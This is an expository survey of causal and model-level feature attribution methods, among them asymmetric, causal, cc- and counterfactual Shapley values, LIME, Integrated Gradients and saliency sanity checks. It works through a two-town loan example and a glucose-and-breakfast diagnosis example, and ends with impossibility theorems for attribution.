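Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP accounts for whether the balance affects the credit score or the credit score affects the balance. Several research groups have therefore added a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph describes the world that the application form records, so the resulting Shapley values are meant to provide information about world-level causation.

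In the first of the two hypothetical towns, a high balance raises a person's credit score, so the arrow runs from B to C. In the second, a good credit score helps people to save, so the arrow runs from C to B. The bank's model and data are the same in both towns, so marginal and conditional SHAP scores are the same too, but scores that use the causal graph can differ.

### Putting causes first

The ordinary Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which features can be added. Frye, Rowat and Feige's *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020) uses only the orders that put known causes before their effects. It keeps the conditional value function, so a feature that has been added still counts as evidence about those that haven't.

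- In the first town the balance comes first and lowers the expected output from 0.4 to 0. The credit score then changes nothing. The scores are 0 for C and −0.40 for B.
- In the second town the credit score comes first and raises the expected output from 0.4 to 0.8. The low balance then takes it down to 0. The scores are +0.40 for C and −0.80 for B.

Counting only some feature orders deliberately breaks the symmetry axiom. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and symmetry requires them to share the credit equally, even if the user would rather give it all to the cause. The other axioms still hold, but they no longer determine a single set of scores, because the user has to choose which orders to count.

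The method works with very little causal knowledge. An analyst who knows only that age comes before education can impose that constraint and average over the feature orders that satisfy it. Frye and colleagues tried this on the census income data, placing age, sex, native country and race ahead of the eight other features. Sex had a fairly small score under the ordinary Shapley value but the largest of any feature under the asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Its score was higher because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses.

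Reversing the order, so that department comes before gender, is also a way to look for discrimination. In a simulated set of college admissions, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because more women applied to the competitive department. In a second set, men also gave other men referrals that the data did not record, and 64% of men and 36% of women got in. The admission rates alone hardly distinguish the two cases. With the reversed order, the Shapley value for gender was zero in the first set and clearly above zero in the second, whereas ordinary Shapley values for gender would generally be nonzero in both. The test requires someone to decide beforehand that choice of department is a fair reason for a difference in admission rates.

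*Causal Shapley Values*, by Tom Heskes and colleagues, raises two objections. First, conditioning cannot distinguish an effect from a shared cause. If a genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnoea, each is evidence about the other, so conditioning can credit a feature with an influence it doesn't have. Second, the scores can change sharply when an analyst adds an arrow of zero strength to the causal graph. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores ¼. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, although neither affects the other, the scores become 0 and ½.

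### Letting an intervention spread

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Marginal SHAP, when read causally, has the same formula, but its intervention changes only what is entered on the form. Here the intervention changes the features in S in the world, so the features outside S can change in response. In the second town, giving everyone a good credit score would raise the share of people with high balances from 50% to 80%, and approvals would rise to 80% with it. If a good score were only entered on every form, approvals would reach only 50%. In the first town, the two interventions have the same result because credit scores there do not affect balances.

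Causal Shapley values therefore equal the marginal scores in the first town (+0.05 and −0.45) and the conditional scores in the second (+0.20 and −0.60). Conditioning gives the right interventional answer in the second town because the distribution of balances there is the same whether a good credit score is observed or created.

The second town also shows how the method separates direct from indirect effects. If the credit score is added first, it raises the expected output by 0.4. Of this, 0.1 is the direct effect of giving the model a better score while balances stay the same, and 0.3 is the indirect effect through higher balances. If the credit score is added second, it changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders splits the +0.20 into 0.05 direct and 0.15 indirect, whereas marginal scores can only include direct effects.

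Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October and warm for December. Marginal SHAP gave both days nearly the same explanation, based on temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the weight to the season, and causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature. They find the causal values most natural, but they did not run a user study, and all three methods give defensible answers to different questions. Marginal SHAP is right to treat the two days as alike if the question is what the program does with its temperature input.

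This method requires much less information than a full causal graph. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and says whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from features affecting each other. For the bicycles, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather. The choice between a common cause and mutual influence can change the scores.

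*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-Interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced do-Shapley values, a close relative of causal Shapley values. The value function is E[Y | do(S = s)], where Y is the real outcome rather than a model's prediction of it. The scores are the same as causal Shapley values if Y is the bank's decision, because the model produces that decision, but they can be quite different if Y is whether the applicant repays. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets out the usual requirements: a known graph, a nonzero probability for every combination of values, and effects that can be calculated from the available data. The graph may include hidden common causes as long as the last condition holds.

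*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that identifying the effects of the d single-feature interventions is enough to meet that condition, even though d features have 2^d possible sets, each with its own intervention. It also gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows with the number of "irreducible" sets in the causal model, which ranges from d to 2^d depending on the graph. The algorithm can save a lot of computation, but someone must first supply the graph.

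All of these methods give each feature one score. In the second town, the credit score affects the bank's decision both directly and through the balance, and a single score combines the two effects. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) instead assign credit to the graph's arrows, so that a user can follow influence through the whole graph. They prove that their method is the only one to satisfy a version of the Shapley axioms generalized to graphs. As with the other methods, the causal information has to come from the graph.

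### Breakfast and diabetes

Models often predict a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that ordinary Shapley values can mislead badly in this situation. In their example a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U.

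G is glucose, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, which 15% of patients do. C is now the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast instead of the credit score, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. U is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and both raise glucose.

Consider two patients who both have a glucose level of 130. One ate 20 units of carbohydrate and the other ate 100. Without diabetes, the first patient's expected glucose would be 93, so 130 is suspicious. The second patient's would be 125, so breakfast accounts for nearly all of it. Bayes' rule gives

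P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 109.3)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability of diabetes is over 99% for the patient who ate little and below 0.1% for the one who ate a lot.

Carbohydrates now look protective, although one breakfast has no effect on whether a person has diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a variable that two arrows point into. Conditioning on a collider makes its causes informative about each other even if they are independent, which is called collider bias. Breakfast is a suppressor variable because it does not help predict diabetes by itself, but improves the prediction by accounting for some of the variation in glucose.

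This effect appears in one of the two orders that the Shapley value averages over. If breakfast is added first, the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. If glucose is added first, the probability is about 18%, and adding the large breakfast then lowers it to almost zero. Averaging the two changes gives the large breakfast a score of about −0.09.

Martin and Haufe change how the other features enter the calculation. The feature under study is still observed, but the features that form its context are set by intervention. The contribution of a feature X in the context of a set S becomes

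E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and the usual Shapley weights average these contributions. Suppose somebody sets the patient's glucose to 130 by an infusion. The reading is then no longer evidence of diabetes or of breakfast, because neither produced it. Learning what the patient ate leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%, so breakfast scores zero in both orders.

| Patient with glucose of 130 | Carbohydrates, Shapley | Glucose, Shapley | Carbohydrates, cc-Shapley | Glucose, cc-Shapley |
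|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate 20 | +0.41 | +0.44 | 0 | +0.44 |
| Ate 100 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |

The glucose scores stay the same because nothing in the example affects breakfast, so observing what someone ate gives the same probabilities as deciding it for them. The cc-Shapley scores also no longer add up to the difference between the patient's probability and the average. For the patient who ate little, that difference is 0.84, but the scores add up to 0.44.

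The paper's theorem generalizes breakfast's score of zero. If the graph contains no open path between a feature and the outcome, meaning no path along which the graph implies an association, the feature's cc-Shapley score is zero. This holds because an intervention removes the arrows into the variables it sets, and removing arrows cannot open a closed path.

The theorem protects against collider bias but not against associations produced by a common cause. Smoking causes both stained fingers and lung cancer, so stained fingers would get a nonzero cc-Shapley score for cancer. In the first town, the credit score gets +0.20, four times its causal Shapley value, because people with good scores tend to have high balances. Martin and Haufe allow such associations on purpose. For example, glucose does not cause diabetes, and do-Shapley values give it zero, which does not help a doctor choose a test.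 So cc-Shapley is better understood as a measure of evidence with collider bias removed than as a measure of causes.

It also answers a question about the disease, not about a diagnostic program. Martin and Haufe find that causal Shapley values, applied to a trained model, again give large breakfasts a negative score, which they call false. The score is false as a claim about diabetes, but a good diagnostic model has to use breakfast, and changing that entry from 20 to 100 would take its output from over 99% to almost zero. A score of zero would therefore mislead someone auditing the program.

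The experimental results match the theory. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each and measured how the coefficient of one feature changed when a second entered the calculation. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it moved the coefficient far from its original value, but intervening on it did not. The conditions were favourable, because they recovered the graphs from the data with an algorithm designed for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, the same kind of model they had used to generate the data.

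In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, and diabetes and body mass index both affected two blood-sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective, while cc-Shapley gave it the correct sign.

In a real-data example, the researchers used measurements of eight proteins and tried to predict the level of one of them, PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA on its own. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. There was no independent answer to check these values against. The researchers fitted a causal model to a published graph and calculated the scores on data sampled from that model, so the result depends on the graph being right.

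### One person instead of an average

Causal and do-Shapley values average over the whole population, even though the bank has already seen this applicant's form. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, argue that an explanation of one event should use what is known about that event. They require a feature to score zero if changing it could not have altered the outcome in any circumstances consistent with the observations, and show that earlier causal Shapley values can violate this requirement.

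One example uses images of coloured digits in which low digits are pale and zeros are white. Changing the hue of a white digit does nothing, so hue cannot affect how a classifier labels a zero. Scores based on population-wide interventions still gave hue some credit for images of zeros. The new measure, counterfactual Shapley values, gave ranges for hue that always included a score of 0.

The measure uses counterfactuals, the third level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. It starts with the actual applicant, replaces some features with those of a randomly chosen person, and calculates how everything those features affect would have changed for this applicant. The resulting change in the outcome is the value of that set of features, and the usual Shapley formula combines these values into a contribution for each feature.

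In the loan example, even a correct causal graph and unlimited experiments would not determine the counterfactual Shapley values. The first town came in two versions that share the same graph and that no experiment on the town's population could distinguish. In one version, this applicant's credit score would stay high whatever happened to the balance, and the values are +0.05 for the credit score and −0.45 for the balance. In the other, a higher balance would lower the applicant's credit score. Replacing the balance alone can no longer get the applicant the loan, and neither can replacing the credit score alone, but replacing both succeeds 40% of the time, so each feature gets −0.20.

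Lee and colleagues prove more generally that when all variables are yes-or-no, observational data alone give no information about these scores. But their measure comes closer to having a causal foundation than the other graph-based Shapley values. They define what it means for a feature to have no causal effect, and prove that such features score zero and that other features do so only by coincidence. Their notion of cause is broader than the but-for test. For example, the good credit score gets +0.05 in the first version because it would have mattered if the balance had been high.

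### Whether explanation requires the true causal model

Karimi makes the strongest case for causal graphs in his position paper. He argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the ground truth, which is the causal model of the system in question. He sorts the field into six questions:

1. What explains how the data are distributed?
2. What underlying factors produced them?
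3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did it make this decision?
6. Why would a different input have led to a different decision?

His first theorem is that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six. This is nearly true by definition, because such a model determines every observational, interventional and counterfactual quantity, and Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true model implies.

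The second theorem is that the true model is also necessary. A model with even one wrong equation, or the wrong distribution for its outside influences, must give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. The proof assumes that the questions are "separating", meaning that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of them. The theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption, because a wrong model differs from the true one.

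The assumption can also cause problems. Suppose that in one model a person's balance equals income plus luck, and in another it equals income minus bad luck, where bad luck is luck with the sign reversed. The equations differ, but both models give the same answer to every question about incomes and balances. Karimi defends the assumption by arguing that models with the same observational distribution but different arrows will give different answers about some intervention or counterfactual. This defense does not cover models that differ only in how they describe hidden influences.

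Even with the assumption, the theorem does not show that any single question requires the whole model. The two towns have different causal models, so the effects would differ if a benefactor filled everyone's account. But the answer to question 3 is the same in both, because the bank runs the same program. Karimi's proof for that question considers someone who has only records of past inputs and outputs, whom hidden causes could mislead. Someone who can run the program is much better placed to answer it.

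Karimi anticipates the objection that his standard is unattainable. He calls it a normative ideal and compares it to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers approximate without ever having it. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Researchers can compare two classifiers on new data even if they don't know the best one. They can't similarly test a claim about what would have happened to one applicant with a different balance, because nobody observes that outcome.

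He also accepts that partial causal knowledge is useful, and recommends checking how much explanations change when the causal model changes a little. He says that the causal detail required depends on what the user wants to do. Correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases. These positions are sensible and much weaker than the claim that explanation needs the true model.

### Questions that need no graph of the world

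Karimi's view conflicts with Janzing and colleagues' argument that one can answer questions about the program itself without causal knowledge of the world. Heskes and colleagues accept that argument but have a different purpose. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using the word "explanation" for both purposes.

Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, propose a measure that needs very little knowledge of the graph. They calculate how much the probability of a positive output changes when one yes-or-no feature is switched from 0 to 1 and every other feature is held fixed. For the rejected applicant, the credit score has an effect of 0, because switching it with the balance held low doesn't change the output. The balance has an effect of 1, because switching it with the credit score held high changes the output from 0 to 1. These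 scores agree with the but-for test in both towns.

Li and colleagues prove that, if no common causes are hidden and the data reflect the causal structure faithfully, one needs to know only the output's direct causes to estimate these effects from data, and can find those causes without learning the rest of the graph. Like other measures that consider one feature at a time, theirs misses cases in which two features must change together, so they add combined features to catch some of these cases.

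The argument for doing without a graph is weaker when the explanation uses features that are not the model's inputs. An image classifier takes pixels, for example, but people want to know whether it relies on a smile. No one can set a smile directly as an input, and a smile may be correlated with lighting or age in the photographs. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) learn a causal graph over such high-level features and the model's predictions, allowing for hidden common causes. Their aim is to distinguish features that influence the predictions from features that are only correlated with them.

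*Counterfactual Explainability of Black-Box Prediction Models* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) borrows an idea from twin studies, which estimate how much of the variation in a trait is genetic. It uses counterfactual outputs to measure how much of the variation in a model's output is due to a group of inputs, and it also scores interactions between inputs. When the inputs affect one another, this method needs a causal graph too.

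### When nobody knows the graph

For most data sets, nobody has a complete causal graph. Frye and colleagues point out that machine-learning data often contain hundreds or thousands of features, and that algorithms that discover causal graphs vary widely in performance. These algorithms usually assume that no hidden common causes exist and that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure. Karimi adds that the number of samples required can grow exponentially with the number of features.

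More data would not always identify the causal graph. If X affects Y and Y affects Z, then X and Z are independent once Y is known. The same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if Y causes both X and Z. Observational data can therefore narrow the possibilities to a class of graphs, but not always to a single graph. With only two correlated features, as in the loan example, the independences in the data do not show which way the arrow points.

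This table shows how much the numbers depend on that arrow. Each cell gives the credit score's number, then the balance's, for the same rejected applicant and bank.

| Measure | First town (balance affects credit score) | Second town (credit score affects balance) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | +0.05, −0.45 | +0.05, −0.45 |
| Conditional SHAP | +0.20, −0.60 | +0.20, −0.60 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, causes first | 0, −0.40 | +0.40, −0.80 |
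| Causal Shapley, or do-Shapley for the decision | +0.05, −0.45 | +0.20, −0.60 |
| cc-Shapley | +0.20, −0.45 | +0.20, −0.60 |

If the analyst picks the wrong town, the causal Shapley value of the credit score is wrong by a factor of four, and the asymmetric value changes from 0 to +0.40. An analyst who cannot determine the causal direction can still calculate the scores under each plausible graph and report what they have in common. In this example, the low balance counts against the applicant in every row for both towns, but the size of the credit score's contribution depends on an arrow in the graph that nobody has checked.

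## Gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients

An analyst who only wants to know how the bank's program responds to its inputs doesn't need a causal graph of the world. The gradient, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and Integrated Gradients all change the inputs and record the output, so their scores are the same in both towns. The gradient changes one input by a tiny amount, LIME makes many random changes near the original input, and Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together along a straight line.

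A gradient requires inputs that vary continuously, so suppose that C and B can take any value from 0 to 1 and that the model's output is f(C, B) = C × B. This formula gives the bank's decisions on the four possible applications. The rejected applicant still has C = 1 and B = 0, so the output is 0.

### The slope at one input

The gradient consists of one slope per feature:

∂f/∂xⱼ = the limit, as h shrinks to 0, of [f(x with xⱼ + h in place of xⱼ) − f(x)] / h.

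For the applicant, ∂f/∂C = B = 0 and ∂f/∂B = C = 1. Changing the credit score has no effect while the balance is zero, and raising the balance raises the output at a rate of 1. This agrees with the but-for test. The definition is causal at the level of the model because it describes an intervention on one input with the others held fixed.

But a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets a score of 0. Yet the feature is a but-for cause of the output, because setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

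The gradient can also depend on the formula's values at inputs that nobody submits. The formula C × B² gives the same decision as C × B on all four applications, but its gradient at (1, 0) is 0 for both features. If the form accepts only 0 and 1, the bank's decisions can't show which of the two formulas it uses.

### A linear fit near the input

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It divides an input into components that people can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and switches off random subsets of them. It runs the model on each altered input and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one with few nonzero weights, to the outputs. The fit minimises

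Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here z is an altered input, z′ records which components are still present, and Ω penalizes complexity. The factor π gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original, as measured by the distance D, and σ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance.

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new data. Unlike the accuracy figure, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

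In the loan example, suppose LIME uses all four applications, omits the penalty, and sets D² to the number of changed entries. An application with one changed entry then has weight w = exp(−1/σ²), and the fitted weights are 1/(1 + w) for B and w/(1 + w) for C. The balance matters only when the credit score is high, so its fitted weight is the weighted share of applications with C = 1. Likewise, the credit score's fitted weight is the weighted share with B = 1.

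With σ = 1, C gets 0.27 and B gets 0.73. A very small σ gives C 0 and B 1, the same as the gradient, and a very large σ gives each ½. All of these values are averages of interventions on the model, but the analyst's choice of σ determines whether the credit score looks irrelevant or as important as the balance.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear fit may be unfaithful if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input. They add that the chosen components may be unable to explain the prediction. For example, no patch of a photograph explains why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Random sampling and fitting also add uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

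### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to avoid the flat regions that defeat the gradient. They chose a baseline x′ to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and added up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

20 to 300 points along the line usually give a good approximation. In the example where the output levels off, the line from 0 to 2 crosses the part where the output rises, so x scores 1.

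The case for Integrated Gradients rests mainly on axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not zero. A feature that never affects the output always scores zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
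- Implementation invariance: two programs that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Other paths from the baseline to the input satisfy all of these except symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry. Averages over several paths can satisfy it as well, such as the Shapley value, which averages over every path that switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time.

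A measure that satisfies implementation invariance can use only what querying the model reveals, so it cannot settle a case like Suzy and Billy's. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP satisfies this axiom, while DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which pass scores backwards through a network's layers, do not.

The axioms don't refer to but-for causes, and a measure can satisfy all of them while giving such a cause a score of zero. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output equals x₁ all along the straight line from baseline to input. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective. But setting x₂ to 0 would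 reduce the output to 0, so x₂ is a but-for cause even though Integrated Gradients gives it no credit.

The method has still been useful for debugging. When its inventors applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. This led them to discover a flaw in the architecture that had kept the network from properly combining information about neighbouring atoms.

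### Scores for the rejected applicant

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero. For the loan, (0, 0) fits that advice, but both features score zero because the model rejects the baseline too, which leaves no difference in output to divide between them. A feature that has its baseline value also always scores zero, so a low balance is never blamed for a rejection if the baseline balance is just as low. A black pixel scores zero against a black baseline image, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

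Explaining a rejection requires a baseline that the model approves. With the approved baseline (1, 1), the credit score has an attribution of 0 because it does not change, while the balance falls from 1 to 0 and has an attribution of −1. With the baseline (0, 1), which the model also rejects, the attributions are +½ for the credit score and −½ for the balance. One can also average the attributions over baselines drawn from the bank's applicants.

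| Measure | C (credit score) | B (balance) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 1) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over applicants | +0.05 | −0.45 |

The last row equals marginal SHAP because the model is a product of two features. In general, the two methods give different results.

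The balance has opposite signs under the gradient and Integrated Gradients because the two methods measure different changes. The gradient of +1 means that raising the balance would raise the output, while the Integrated Gradients score of −1 means that the low balance lowers the output relative to the baseline's.

### Randomising the model

Axioms do not show whether a saliency map, a heatmap laid over a photograph, reflects anything the network has learned. Researchers often judged these maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be misleading, because an edge detector, which has no access to the network, produces maps that look much like those of some popular methods.

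"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The model-randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The data-randomisation test trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original network's. If the maps stay the same, they cannot help anyone debug what the network has learned.

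Randomising the network's layers changed the gradient's maps but hardly changed those of Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was random.

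Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned what failing a sanity check means. When an image contains only a single digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit, which is also the correct explanation for a trained network, so the two maps can match even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right one.

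They call the choice of task a confounder, which is slightly odd because the experimenter replaces the network directly and nothing else determines which network produces the map. It is simpler to say that the effect of replacing the network depends on the task. Their practical conclusion that a method may fail on one task and pass on another still holds.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. First, the test favours noisy methods. Random noise gets almost the best possible result because two unrelated noise maps are not similar. Second, randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers filter out a patch of water, the upper layers cannot use it, so a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals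 past a layer, the outputs stayed correlated with the original ones even after the researchers randomised a layer.

People still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) warns that similarity can remain deceptively high after randomisation. Because the test intervenes on the model, not the input, passing it shows that the explanation depends on the weights but is not evidence that the scores measure the effects of the inputs.

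### What a complete and linear score can hide

Completeness and linearity limit which attributions are possible, and this is easiest to see in a model that uses only one feature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that completeness and sensitivity then allow only one score for that feature: the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. They consider these axioms too restrictive and prefer to build attributions from very simple functions.

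Suppose an applicant has a balance of 0.5 and wants to know whether a slightly higher balance would help. The three models below use only the balance, and their outputs follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Balance | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Flat model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falling model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP both give the balance a score of 0.5 in all three models. A higher balance would help under the rising model, make no difference under the flat one and hurt under the falling one.

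Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with a feature near the input, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and applies a rule h that maps them to a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

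Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, over all the models for which it is true. Sensitivity, which here has nothing to do with the axiom, is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it, over all the models for which the alternative is true. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability t has a specificity of 1 − t and a sensitivity of t. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule h,

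specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

In their definitions, a method is complete if the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP satisfies both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough along the line, but not all models are. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its gradient does not exist there.

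The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline distribution includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

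The proof generalises the table using two models, one that rises near the input and one that falls. It adjusts each model's slope outside the neighbourhood until f(x) minus the average output over the baseline is the same for both. Completeness and linearity then force the feature's scores to be equal, and the other features can score zero in both models. The rule h receives the same numbers in both cases, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability t. Since it keeps the null hypothesis with probability 1 − t in the rising model and rejects it with probability t in the falling one, specificity can be at most 1 − t and sensitivity at most t.

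Two models can share an attribution because any summary of a model loses information. The theorem is significant because these models can differ on exactly what the user is asking about.

The theorem covers marginal SHAP, which Janzing and colleagues justified causally, as an intervention on the model. A measure can therefore have an interventional definition and still fail to answer the user's question.

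Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that made the inference the theorem rules out. The study, of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk. A Shapley value of zero can also occur when the model is sensitive to the feature but its output at that input happens to equal its average output.

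Later papers have misreported the result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The two properties can coexist, and the theorem is about methods that have both.

Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of a different impossibility result. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can include every feature, be faithful to each model, and remain stable under retraining at the same time. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings. If a lender retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed, the main reason it gives a rejected applicant may change from income to debt.

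### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often these methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues first consider a simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the signs of the attribution and the slope at x = 1 disagree between a quarter and half of the time.

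For example, let n = 2 and a = 1, and let the baseline be −0.8 or +0.8 with equal probability. The output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output over the two baseline values is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so a small increase in x would raise the output.

The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, which the proposition does not state. Under that assumption, the attribution is positive only if a is greater than some number above 2, while the slope is positive whenever a is greater than 1/n, which is at most ½. So the signs disagree at least when a is between ½ and 2, which has a probability of about 29%. If the baseline is the single point 0.87 and n = 2, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. The figure of a quarter therefore holds for baselines that average zero, but not for every baseline the proposition allows.

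The experiments are better evidence of how the methods perform in practice. The researchers used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess, E. coli proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test inputs. To find the correct attributions, they ran the network on 20 copies of the input, varying one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

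The researchers tested attributions on two tasks. For recourse, they used whether the attribution was above a threshold to judge whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. For spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, they used whether the size of the attribution was above a threshold to judge whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They tried 40 thresholds for each task.

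SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Local methods (the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images.

The task favours local methods, since the right answer depends only on the model's behaviour near the input. The experiments do not test how well a method explains why an output differs from the average, which is what some users want to know. The image results are also hard to interpret, because the researchers checked ten individual pixels per image, and one pixel may have very little effect on a network's output. But many people read a positive score as advice to raise a feature, and the tabular results are damaging for that use.

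### Asking the model directly

The theorem guarantees failure only in the worst case. A method could be right about most models that people train and still have a specificity of zero, because one exception is enough. The theorem also does not cover linear models, where the attributions do show whether each feature raises or lowers the output, provided that the input differs from the baseline. It does not cover the original loan form either, because the form's entries can only be 0 or 1.

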